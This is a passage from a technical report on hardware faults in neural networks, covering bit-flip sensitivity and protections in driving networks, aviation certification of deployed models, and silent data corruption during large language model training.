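*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) uses a natural rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the level in New York City. Suppose a processor makes 100 errors while 10¹¹ neutrons pass through each square centimetre, which takes about eight hours in the beam. At the natural rate, it would make about 13 errors in a billion hours. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would together have about five such errors a year.

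That example is invented, because Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative rates, to protect commercially sensitive information. A safety case therefore cannot take its fault rate from their paper. They also aimed to test the processor and not the main memory, where OpenPilot keeps its weights.

The study's most useful finding is that researchers need to simulate more than single bit flips. One particle can disturb the circuit that schedules work on the processor and corrupt the results of 32 parallel calculations at once. Simulating a mixture of such faults in the detector YOLOv3 gave a rate of critical errors close to the rate in the beam. Simulating only single bit flips gave a rate 3.5 times lower in half precision and 8.7 times lower in single precision, so a developer who injects only single flips could underestimate *h* considerably.

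### The belief that networks tolerate faults

Engineers have good reasons to expect neural networks to withstand damage. Many networks have more weights than they need, and developers can often delete a large share with little loss in performance. Some training methods switch off randomly chosen neurons, so the network learns to work without them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that later layers of a transformer, the design behind language models, can partly correct errors from earlier ones.

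Random fault injection supports this expectation. In simulations by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, only 2.9% of single-bit flips in single-precision calculations affected YOLOv3's output, compared with 9.3% in half precision.

Errors in a small set of bits can severely reduce a neural network's accuracy. Breier and colleagues describe earlier work in which one well-chosen bit flip made a 32-bit classifier lose more than 90% of its accuracy, and about 13 flips made a network with integer weights misclassify nearly every image. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, while flipping an exponent bit can multiply it by 10³⁸, so a network's tolerance of deleted weights is weak evidence that it tolerates exponent flips.

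In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) flipped every bit of a small digit classifier, one at a time. In 48% of its weights, at least one flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. This is compatible with the claim that most flips are harmless, because each weight has 32 bits. If each of those weights has one dangerous bit, dangerous bits make up only about 1.5% of the total.

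The same pattern appears in integer networks, though less sharply. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) found that the top two bits of an 8-bit weight accounted for about 87% of the damage. *SANAI* (2026) reports that the damage in one image classifier was concentrated in 1% of its weights.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) make the belief more precise in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. They calculated the expected squared error from random flips and found it is smaller in networks with lower precision, fewer connections, fewer layers and bounded activations (values the network computes from its input, as opposed to stored weights). Designers can use these results to make a network less sensitive to flips on average, but a low average error does not limit the error that the worst flip can cause.

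### Error-correcting memory and duplicated computation

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word of data, typically 8 for every 64. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, but three or more can go unnoticed. Ma and Bloom simulated radiation in which a third of the strikes flipped several neighbouring bits. With error correction, their networks could accumulate 1.62 times as many flipped bits as they could without it before the prediction error rose by 5%. For a 50% rise, the ratio was only 1.07, because multi-bit flips had become the main problem.

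Error correction in memory also does not fix mistakes in calculation. In the beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that it reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22% in three detectors and classifiers, but about tenfold in plain matrix multiplication. The networks would have tolerated many of the errors it removed. The share of silent errors that were critical rose from 8% to 61% in one detector and from 5% to 25% in another. The safer conclusion is that error correction did not reduce critical errors. Taken literally, the figures imply that it made them several times more common, but it has no obvious way of doing that. Crashes became up to 30% more frequent, because the processor stops when it detects a double flip.

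Running the network twice and comparing the answers can detect a temporary fault in the calculation. With three copies, the system can take a majority vote and continue operating. According to Ma and Bloom, triplicated hardware takes more than three times the chip area and power. If all the copies read the same corrupted weight from memory, they will produce the same wrong answer, so each copy needs its own stored weights.

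### Limits on activation values

Limiting the activations protects the network with less overhead. Developers run the network on normal data, record the smallest and largest values in each layer, and make the program cut off anything outside that range. This keeps the enormous values produced by a weight of 10³⁸ from spreading through the rest of the network.

Schmedding and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called Ranger, on four faults in the Learning by Cheating network. For faults in layers 10 and 30, it reduced the accident rate from 100% to zero. For a fault in layer 37, the rate stayed at 100%, and for one in layer 38, it fell only from 85% to 78%. Layers 37 and 38 are at the end of the network, so a value that has been cut off at the limit but is still wrong goes almost directly into the planned path.

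Ranger gives little protection in 8-bit networks. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in most layers Ranger's limits are the smallest and largest numbers the format can hold, so a wrong value almost never falls outside them. Ma and Bloom likewise found almost no benefit in their 8-bit networks.

### Checksums on matrix products

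Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test the result without repeating the whole multiplication. For a product *C* = *AB*, each row of *C* should add up to the same total as the matching row of *A* multiplied by the row sums of *B*. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

- The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
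- The row sums of *B* are 11 and 15, so the second row of *C* should add up to 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
- If a flipped bit changes 50 to 114, the row adds up to 157 and the check finds a difference of 64.

*V-ABFT* (2026) explains how a second checksum can locate the error. This checksum multiplies each entry in the row by its column number, then adds the results. In the example, this total is too high by 128. Dividing 128 by the error of 64 gives 2, so the wrong entry is in the second column, and subtracting 64 from that entry repairs it. The repair works only if the row has a single error.

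With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on perfect hardware, so the check needs a threshold. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set one for a 16-bit format, aiming for one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits, or 76%, short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits, but these matter less because they changed a number by at most about 3%. Some exponent flips are hard to detect because they shrink a number almost to zero, which changes the row total by no more than the number itself. Khosla also cites tests on faulty data-centre machines in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15.

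*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites an average overhead of 8.89% for a checksum built into a graphics processor's multiplication code. The extra memory traffic from such checks is especially burdensome in language models, so *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes checking only selected layers.

Khosla's test changed only the result of the multiplication. If a weight in *B* is already wrong before the multiplication starts, the program computes both totals from the same wrong weight, so they agree. To catch the faults that STAFI injects, developers would have to calculate the row sums of *B* from a good copy of the weights and store them safely. They could also compare all the weights with a stored checksum at regular intervals. Supercombo's weights take up only about 23 megabytes in single precision, so the computer could do this often. The checks would need to be frequent because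 STAFI's right-steering faults led to a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average.

### Whether ordinary tests reveal sensitivity to bit flips

An accuracy test runs the network with its correct weights, so it does not measure the effect of a changed weight. Pranto and colleagues compared two versions of their digit classifier, the first trained in the standard way and the second with their own method, which penalises sensitivity to changes in the weights. The first had an accuracy of 98.73% and the second 98.66%, but the share of weights with a dangerous bit was 48% in the first and 39% in the second. An assessor who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to prefer the second network.

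Tests with small changes to the weights are not a good substitute either. Pranto and colleagues also tried an existing method that trains networks to withstand small, bounded weight changes, but 47% of the weights still had a dangerous bit, almost as many as with standard training.

Making a network robust to changes in its input may even make it less tolerant of memory faults. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small digit classifier on images altered to fool it. It became better at resisting such images, but its accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of a normally trained network. The evidence is limited because they simulated faults by setting weights to zero, ran each experiment only five times, and got results that sometimes varied by more than 30 percentage points. Still, it is enough to rule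 out using input robustness as evidence of fault tolerance. The robustness proofs in the previous section are not evidence of fault tolerance either, because they do not cover the network that a flipped bit produces.

Developers can measure sensitivity directly by injecting faults into the network that will run in the car. Schmedding and colleagues note that functional safety standards for cars and aircraft highly recommend simulated fault injection. Retraining the network or changing its number format can change which bits are dangerous even if the test accuracy stays the same, so developers should repeat the fault injection after either change.

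## Aircraft certification and the match between trained and deployed model

Conversion can change a network's outputs even when the hardware works perfectly. The road-vehicle safety cases described earlier mostly leave this risk to another document or a later stage. In aviation, the applicant (the company seeking approval for its equipment) must show that the program on the aircraft still behaves like the trained model. The applicant therefore has to support a large part of the no-software-fault assumption with evidence.

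### How DO-178C and DO-254 work

DO-178C (2011) is the main standard for airborne software, and DO-254 (2000) is its counterpart for electronic hardware. Under DO-178C, developers refine the system's requirements into detailed software requirements, then into a design and code. They record which earlier item each requirement, design element and piece of code implements, so that a reviewer can find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. They test the program against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests executed. The amount of evidence required depends on the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety).

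DO-254 sets similar requirements for circuits. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of a network split between an ordinary processor and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. DO-178C covers the processor's code, and DO-254 covers the FPGA's design. Both standards mainly target design mistakes. Engineers use a separate safety assessment of the whole system to estimate how often parts fail at random.

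Suppose a display must show a warning below 500 feet. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the altitude with 500 and trace it to that requirement. In a network that recognises runways, the reviewer can trace a multiplication to the network's layout, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.213 and not 0.3. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a new standard, identifies this as a gap in current certification. A machine develops the low-level design, and engineers cannot trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs.

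Measuring how much of the code the tests executed also helps little. The code that Gauffriau and colleagues wrote for their network has no if-then-else branches, so a single input can execute nearly all of it. DO-178C can still assure the code that multiplies and adds the weights, but evidence that the weights are good has to come from the data and the tests. That evidence applies to the aircraft only if the deployed model matches the trained one.

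### What the new guidance requires

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, covers this match in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It has twelve objectives for implementing a model. The applicant must, among other things:

- set tolerances for comparing the deployed model's outputs with the trained model's;
- identify every conversion and optimisation step, with the tools and hardware it uses, and validate its effect on the model;
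- develop the resulting program under the existing software and hardware guidance;
- assess differences between the training platform and the one used for verification, such as different mathematical libraries;
- evaluate the deployed model's performance, stability and robustness, and test it on the target hardware.

If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, the applicant has to send it back to the learning process for verification. EASA lists the Winograd method among the optimisations it may allow at this stage. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, Winograd produced more wrong answers inside certified regions than any other method, so the applicant still needs to check that the results stay within the tolerances.

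The committee's own standard will be called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, its European partner. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that the draft places a document called the machine learning model description between training and implementation. This description must define every operation unambiguously, and the deployed model must preserve the description's meaning. Gauffriau and colleagues read an earlier draft as requiring the deployed model to reproduce the trained model exactly. Valot and colleagues consider the wording open to interpretation and argue that preserving the properties verified in training is enough.

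The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. Applicants will not be able to use it above level C, the level for failures with major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. The committee treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct or not, and its supporting hardware as a source of random failures. The road-vehicle standards divide the work in the same way.

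None of this was binding law at the start of December 2026. Issue 02 of the concept paper dates from March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 from 3 June 2026, according to a September conference paper (EASA, 2026). The consultation on Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, ended on 12 August. EASA published its rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation, and it was still a proposal in September 2026. It sets out detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA had said that Issue 02 would serve as a basis for formal rules, so its twelve objectives are a reasonable guide to what applicants should prepare for.

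The committee had aimed to publish ARP6983 / ED-324 in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Meanwhile, regulators can use the guidance case by case. For example, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to Issue 01 of EASA's concept paper.

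### What can go wrong in each conversion step

A trained model usually goes through five steps before it runs on an aircraft. The table lists one possible fault and one check for each step.

| Step | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Export to a common format | The exporter changes how a layer treats the edges of an image | Compare each layer's outputs before and after export |
| Quantisation | A total exceeds the largest integer, so that 127 + 1 becomes −128 in 8 bits | Calculate the largest total each neuron can reach |
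| Code generation | The generator swaps the rows and columns of a weight matrix | Trace each block of code to the model description and compare outputs |
| Compilation | The compiler merges a multiplication and an addition, which changes the rounding | Turn off optimisation, or compare outputs with and without it |
| Execution on target | The network finishes too late, and the display repeats an old answer | Establish the worst-case execution time on that processor |

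Gauffriau and colleagues found a problem of the first kind in max pooling, an operation that shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. When the windows do not fit the image exactly, the program pads the image's edges. The Keras library's "same" setting pads only the right and bottom, while PyTorch's padding setting pads both sides.

A max-pooling layer with windows of two values can turn the row 3, 7, 2, 5, 4 into different outputs in Keras and PyTorch. With Keras's padding, the windows are (3, 7), (2, 5) and (4, padding), which gives 7, 5, 4. With PyTorch's padding of one value, they are (padding, 3), (7, 2) and (5, 4), which gives 3, 7, 5. Both outputs have three values, so the next layer accepts either one without an error message. Gauffriau and colleagues say that the only valid conversion adds an explicit padding layer first.

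To remove such ambiguities, they based their model description on NNEF, a text format that specifies the padding on every side. They also formally specified which operations must finish before others can start, so that engineers can divide a network among several processors without changing what it computes.

Valot and colleagues used ONNX, which has much wider support. They note that, besides having the vague definitions described earlier, ONNX does not specify what happens when a value is too large for its number format. They always had to alter the exported model, automatically or by hand, before a code generator would accept it, and each alteration could introduce a systematic fault.

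An applicant can trust a converter if somebody has qualified it, if it has a long service record, or if a reviewer has compared its input with its output. Valot and colleagues say that without any of these, it is unclear whether the trained and deployed models are equivalent. Even a careful comparison cannot reveal the trained model's own mistakes, because a perfect conversion reproduces them.

### Exact replication

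In exact replication, the deployed model gives the same output as the trained model for every input, down to the last bit. Valot and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which engineers can specify a model:

0. The mathematical operations on ideal numbers.
1. The number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit.
2. The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential.
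3. The hardware unit that performs each operation, where the program stores each intermediate result, and how the processor rounds.

Exact replication requires agreement down to level 3. For example, some processors keep extra digits while a number is in a register and round it when it moves to memory, so a compiler's choice of where to store a number can change the answer. Identical outputs on 10,000 test inputs are strong evidence that the two programs match, but proving that they match on all other inputs requires an argument that both perform equivalent operations in the same order with the same rounding.

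If the deployed model reproduces the trained model's calculations exactly, every test result about the trained model's outputs also applies to the deployed model. This takes a lot of work, because the applicant has to find out how the training library performs each calculation and write code that does the same. The work applies to only one version of the library, which changes regularly. When Gauffriau and colleagues ran a network on an Nvidia board, they could not identify the convolution algorithm that PyTorch had used, so they could not reproduce it exactly.

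### Approximate replication

Approximate replication allows small differences if the trained model passed its tests with enough margin to absorb them. Let *f* be the correct value, *f*₁ the trained model's output and *f*₂ the deployed model's. For an error measure *M* with a limit *R*, Valot and colleagues look for a tolerance ε and a reserve *g* such that

if *M*(*f*, *f*₁) ≤ *R* − *g* and |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)| ≤ ε for every input *x*, then *M*(*f*, *f*₂) ≤ *R*

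For the average absolute error, *g* equals ε. If the limit is 0.07 and the trained model's average error is 0.053, the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's by up to 0.017.

The applicant therefore needs to test the trained model against correct answers to show that it has the reserve, and to compare its outputs with the deployed model's to show that the difference stays within the tolerance. The comparison needs no correct answers, so engineers can run it on far more inputs than they could label.

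Valot and colleagues, most of them at Airbus Helicopters, applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. Their strictest requirement was on R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. The required minimum was 0.83 and the trained model scored 0.841, so their formula allowed a difference of 0.008. They compared several versions with the trained model on 4,288 samples.

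| Version | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| Half precision | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

Only the single-precision version ran on the embedded processor, a type suitable for avionics. The others ran on an Intel server, so their results show the effect of the number format but not of the rest of the conversion. A second network, which estimates loads on the helicopter, gave equally good results on the embedded processor. Valot and colleagues produced its code with two open-source generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, and in both cases the largest difference was 0.0000007.

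The limit of 0.008 is probably too high. The formula for R² uses the trained model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the worst case, conversion pushes every prediction further from the truth, so there is no cancellation. Using the average absolute error instead gives a limit of about 0.003, calculated from the rounded figures in the paper. The single-precision version still passes by a factor of several thousand, but half precision becomes borderline.

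Testing also covers only some inputs, while the formula requires the tolerance to hold for all of them. If the 4,288 samples are a random selection from real flights and none violates the tolerance, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1 in 1,400 inputs exceed it. Valot and colleagues suggest that applicants could state such a probability, and that later research might prove the tolerance for every input.

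Gauffriau and colleagues measured an average difference of about 0.0000001 on their Nvidia board, using 100 random inputs. This is weaker evidence, because an average can hide one large difference. They also compared their code with a PyTorch version they had written from the same model description, so the test would not reveal a mistake in exporting a trained model to that description.

### The same accuracy with different answers

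A converted model can pass an accuracy test and still perform worse than the original on the cases that matter. Suppose a network reports whether a runway is clear, and engineers test it on 10,000 images before and after quantisation.

| Images | Number | Trained model correct | Converted model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet runway at night | 400 | 392 (98%) | 347 (87%) |
| All others | 9,600 | 9,408 (98%) | 9,453 (98.5%) |
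| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 (98%) | 9,800 (98%) |

The converted model corrects 50 of the original model's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, 45 of them on wet runways at night. It still meets a requirement for 98% accuracy overall, but no longer meets a requirement for 95% in each type of weather and lighting. An engineer who compared only the totals would miss this.

Small changes in the scores can change the model's answer when the two highest scores are close. If conversion changes each score by at most ε, the answer stays the same on any image where the highest score leads by more than 2ε. With a tolerance of 0.02, engineers can therefore count the images that the trained model classified correctly with a lead of more than 0.04. If 9,700 of 10,000 test images meet this condition, the converted model must classify at least 97% of the test images correctly. If those 9,700 include only 340 of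 the 400 images of wet runways at night, the guarantee for that group is 85%, and the engineers have reason to test the converted model on that group again.

How much of the earlier evidence the applicant can reuse depends on what the comparison has established.

| Evidence from training | Identical outputs for all inputs | Outputs within a proven tolerance | Same average accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
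| Quality of the test images and labels | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Overall accuracy | Reuse | Reuse if the reserve is large enough | Use the converted model's result |
| Accuracy in each condition | Reuse | Reuse if each condition has enough reserve | Test again |
| Robustness proof | Reuse if it covers rounding | Reuse if its margin exceeds the possible change | Prove again |
| Execution time and memory use | Measure on target | Measure on target | Measure on target |

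EASA's guidance is more cautious than this table, because Issue 02 calls for evaluating the deployed model's performance, stability and robustness regardless. Repeating a test on existing images usually takes little effort once the program runs on the target. The reuse argument saves more work when tests are hard to repeat, such as flight trials or large simulations.

### Cost and complex accelerators

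Developers can object that these requirements would keep useful networks off aircraft. Exact replication is expensive, and large vision networks need graphics processors or other accelerators whose internal operation manufacturers do not fully disclose. EASA says in Issue 02 that its existing hardware guidance covers FPGAs and custom chips but not graphics processors, which need their own guidance partly because tasks sharing such a processor can interfere with each other in complex ways.

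Gauffriau and colleagues' timing results support the objection. Over ten runs on the Nvidia board, one complete pass through the network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds. The code had no branches, so they attribute the variation to the hardware. They conclude that nobody can guarantee a worst-case time on these processors. A system that needs an answer every 40 milliseconds would usually get one in time, but DO-178C requires a justified upper limit.

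Approximate replication is a good way to limit the work of certification because it avoids reverse-engineering the training library. The helicopter networks met their tolerances with ordinary code generators and an embedded processor. EASA also wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk, so an advisory tool should need less evidence than a system that pilots rely on.

The reply is weaker for accelerators, because a close numerical match does not limit the execution time. Small networks can run on simpler processors, and researchers are extending the tools to faster processors, as in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026). For a large vision network, an applicant could reduce its size, move it to an FPGA, or try to agree with the regulator on special conditions for a graphics processor. Either of the first two options may change the network's answers,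 in which case the applicant has to compare the models again.

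## Hardware faults during the training of large language models

A hardware fault during training can change the weights a model learns, so a deployed model can carry the fault's effects even if it matches the trained model exactly. Large language models are especially exposed to such faults because developers train them on thousands of processors for weeks or months.

In each training step, every processor, usually a graphics processor (GPU), runs the model on its own share of a batch of text. The forward pass calculates the model's predictions and the loss, which measures how wrong they are. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The processors average their gradients, and a program called the optimiser uses the average to update the weights. A wrong number from one GPU can therefore change every copy of the model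 in the next step.

### Why a rare fault becomes routine

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for silent data corruption in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their detection system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents. That is one for every 1.94 million GPU-hours, so a single GPU working without a break would have one about every 220 years. For *N* GPUs working at once,

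average time between incidents = 1.94 million hours ÷ *N*

| GPUs | Average time between incidents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 220 years |
| 1,000 | 81 days |
| 16,384 | 5 days |
| 100,000 | 19 hours |

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, and xAI has built a cluster of 100,000, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). If incidents were independent, 16,384 GPUs would have about a 0.2% chance of running for a month without one.

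In practice the incidents were concentrated, with only 13 GPUs causing all 18. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second as engineers removed faulty GPUs. A defective GPU can corrupt results again within seconds, whereas a cluster without one may run for months with no corruption.

### What companies have observed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, of which 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. In *Gemini* (December 2023), Google had similarly written that it could expect such events to affect training "every week or two".

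Google's and Meta's figures agree well, but Google's is an expectation, and Meta's includes only corruption that interrupted the run. At ByteDance's rate, the Llama 3 run would have had about 11 incidents. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so Meta's count of six may be too low.

*Gemini 2.5* (July 2025) reports that during the model's training, Google's engineers immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. They repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which works out to about one in every 6,700 training steps.

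Most of these faults probably come from lasting defects in the GPUs rather than from cosmic rays, the main concern in the memory of a car, because every incident that AEGIS detected was reproducible on the same GPU. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Engineers found a quarter of the faults before putting the GPUs into service, but 40% appeared only after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Ordinary processors can have such defects too. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites tests that found hundreds of defective machines among hundreds of thousands.

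The two ByteDance studies disagree about whether memory is a source of errors. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because memory has error correction, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that the error correction had not reported.

### Comparing the fault-injection studies

Production records show how often faults occur, but engineers seldom know what model they would have got on healthy hardware. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct comparison by training on both healthy machines and faulty ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Faulty machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose where or when the fault occurs. They can control both by injecting faults, but the results then depend on how realistic those faults are.

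*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026) simulated the logic gates of an Nvidia data-centre GPU to find out which wrong numbers a defect produces. Three other studies tested the effects of faults during the training of small language models. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) injected permanent defects, using error patterns from a simulated GPU. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) injected intermittent faults, and *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) injected brief errors.

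| Study | Injected fault | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | A gate stuck at 0 or 1 | None; 63 short test programs | Half of the corrupted values became zero, and 1% became infinite or invalid |
| Tyagi and colleagues | A defect in one of 16 GPUs, active in 0.1% to 100% of steps | 124 and 355 million weights, 7,664 runs | 57% to 76% of runs ended with unchanged quality |
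| Altenbernd and colleagues | A flipped bit in matrix multiplications, about once per 100 steps, lasting up to five steps | 60 million to 1.3 billion weights | The faults wasted 3,000 to 4,000 of 10,000 steps |
| Xia and colleagues | Four flipped bits in each of 100,000 values, in 1% of steps | 124 and 135 million weights | Some errors with little immediate effect did the most lasting damage |

The fault rates in the last two rows are far above Google's one step in 6,700. At lower rates, faults do almost no harm to average quality. Tyagi and colleagues saw no measurable change when the defect was active in up to 1% of steps, and Altenbernd and colleagues saw none at one step in 1,000. These results are good evidence that an occasional fault does little harm to a small model, but weaker evidence about Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion weights, and about GPUs that fail constantly.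 Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied gave a wrong result every time they repeated the same work, while others did so only about once in 100 million repetitions.

#### Which errors fade

The results of Xia and colleagues depend on attention, the part of the model that controls how much the processing of each word draws on other words. Attention compares a "query" from one word with "keys" from the others and uses these comparisons to mix their "values". Errors in the values caused a large jump in the loss, but most of the effect faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end.

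A normalising step after the comparison shrinks the visible error, but the model still draws on the wrong words, and later updates build on the mistake. These experiments covered fewer than 1,000 training steps, so they cannot show whether the damage would last through a full run.

Errors in the backward pass can be worse because they enter the weight updates directly. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these errors caused nearly all the measurable harm, but Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the weights did little damage. The results may differ because Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, while Tyagi and colleagues averaged gradients across 16, which shrank an error in one GPU's gradient to a sixteenth of its size.

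Averaging does not help against the largest errors. An error of 10³⁰ is still about 6 × 10²⁵ after averaging over 16,384 GPUs. Developers therefore also use gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient *g* whose length exceeds a limit *c*:

clipped gradient = (*c* ÷ length of *g*) × *g*

Altenbernd and colleagues point out that if a fault makes the gradient's length infinite, the scaling factor is zero, and the program discards the whole gradient, including the contributions of every healthy GPU. The optimiser then updates the weights using only its running average of earlier gradients.

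#### Damage behind a normal loss

Tyagi and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some runs crashed or ended with visibly worse perplexity. In others, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. On two language tests, models with near-normal perplexity still scored lower than the fault-free model.

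The number format affected how visible the damage was. With the smaller model, 16.7% of runs in a common 16-bit format crashed, and another 11.0% finished with changed perplexity. In an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed, but only 0.5% finished with changed perplexity. The more frequent crashes in the 8-bit format waste more computing time, but a crash is better for a safety argument than changed perplexity because engineers notice it.

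#### How realistic the injected faults are

Flipping a single bit does not simulate a defective GPU well. Among the corrupted values that Tung and colleagues classed as bit flips, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, and the exponent bits changed least often. In the first experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Tests that concentrate on exponent bits may therefore overstate the harm from a typical wrong value, but they may also understate the harm from a typical defect, because a defect can corrupt many values at once in a regular pattern.

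One limit of the simulated GPU is that its output memory initially held zeros, so many values became zero when the defect prevented the GPU from writing a result. In real training, that memory might contain old numbers instead. Harm also varies during training. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study on real faulty hardware, found that harm depends strongly on how stable training is.

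### What a training fault does to the argument

Tests of the finished model include the effects of any training fault on what they measure. If the model passes, a claim that depends only on the score holds even if a fault occurred, but a claim about how the model was trained may not.

| Claim | Effect of silent corruption during training |
|---|---|
| The finished model refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a test | None, if the test itself ran correctly |
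| The training data contained no instructions for making weapons | None, because an arithmetic error does not add documents |
| Developers trained the model exactly as documented | False for the corrupted steps |
| A second run with the same settings would give the same model | Possibly false, even if every setting is identical |
| Removing a dataset made the model safer | Uncertain, because a fault in either run may explain part of the difference |

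The third claim can fail without the training log showing it. If an infinite gradient makes the program skip a step, the log may still list the batch as completed, although the model learned nothing from it. Losing one batch among many thousands will rarely matter, but it could matter more in a short final stage of safety training, where each batch is a larger share of the total.

Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that engineers ran ten times from the same saved weights. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, and then jumped again in later runs at different steps. The cause was a defective GPU. Anyone who had looked only at the third and fourth runs would have concluded that the result was repeatable.

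Hardware faults during testing corrupt the evidence for a safety case. They usually lower the model's score, which is an error on the cautious side in an ordinary accuracy test but makes the model look safer in a test for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model can really solve 21%. If a faulty GPU handles a tenth of the tasks and ruins every answer, the measured score is 0.9 × 21% = 18.9%, and the model passes. Rerunning the test on different GPUs would probably reveal the error, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

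### Checks during training and what they miss

#### Screening the chips

Operators stress-test GPUs before and between training jobs, and Google also scans idle machines. These tests remove the worst GPUs, but Zheng and colleagues found that three such methods caught only 20% to 37.5% of the defective ones. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, though those eight were an unusually hard sample because they had already passed screening.

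Many defects appear only with particular operations and input values, which a general test may never use. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, it would take about 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Another faulty GPU passed every test after a restart, but its fault returned a month later. Passing a test is therefore only weak evidence that a GPU will work correctly over the following year.

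#### Monitoring training signals

Most training programs check for infinite or invalid numbers, and engineers watch for sudden changes in the loss or the size of the gradient. Both take almost no extra computation. But only 1% of the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' simulation were infinite or invalid. A check for such values may catch more than 1% of faults, because one invalid number among thousands of wrong ones is enough to trigger it.

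Zheng and colleagues found that monitoring the loss and gradient detected 25% of real defective GPUs. In their fault-injection tests, it detected about 16% of faults, with an average delay of more than 100 training steps. By then, the training program may have saved corrupted weights in a checkpoint.

Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the weight updates and recompute any step with an abnormal jump. This slowed training by about 1% and brought the final loss back to normal. However, they switched off the injected fault during the recomputation, whereas a GPU with a permanent defect could produce the same error again.

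#### Repeating the computation

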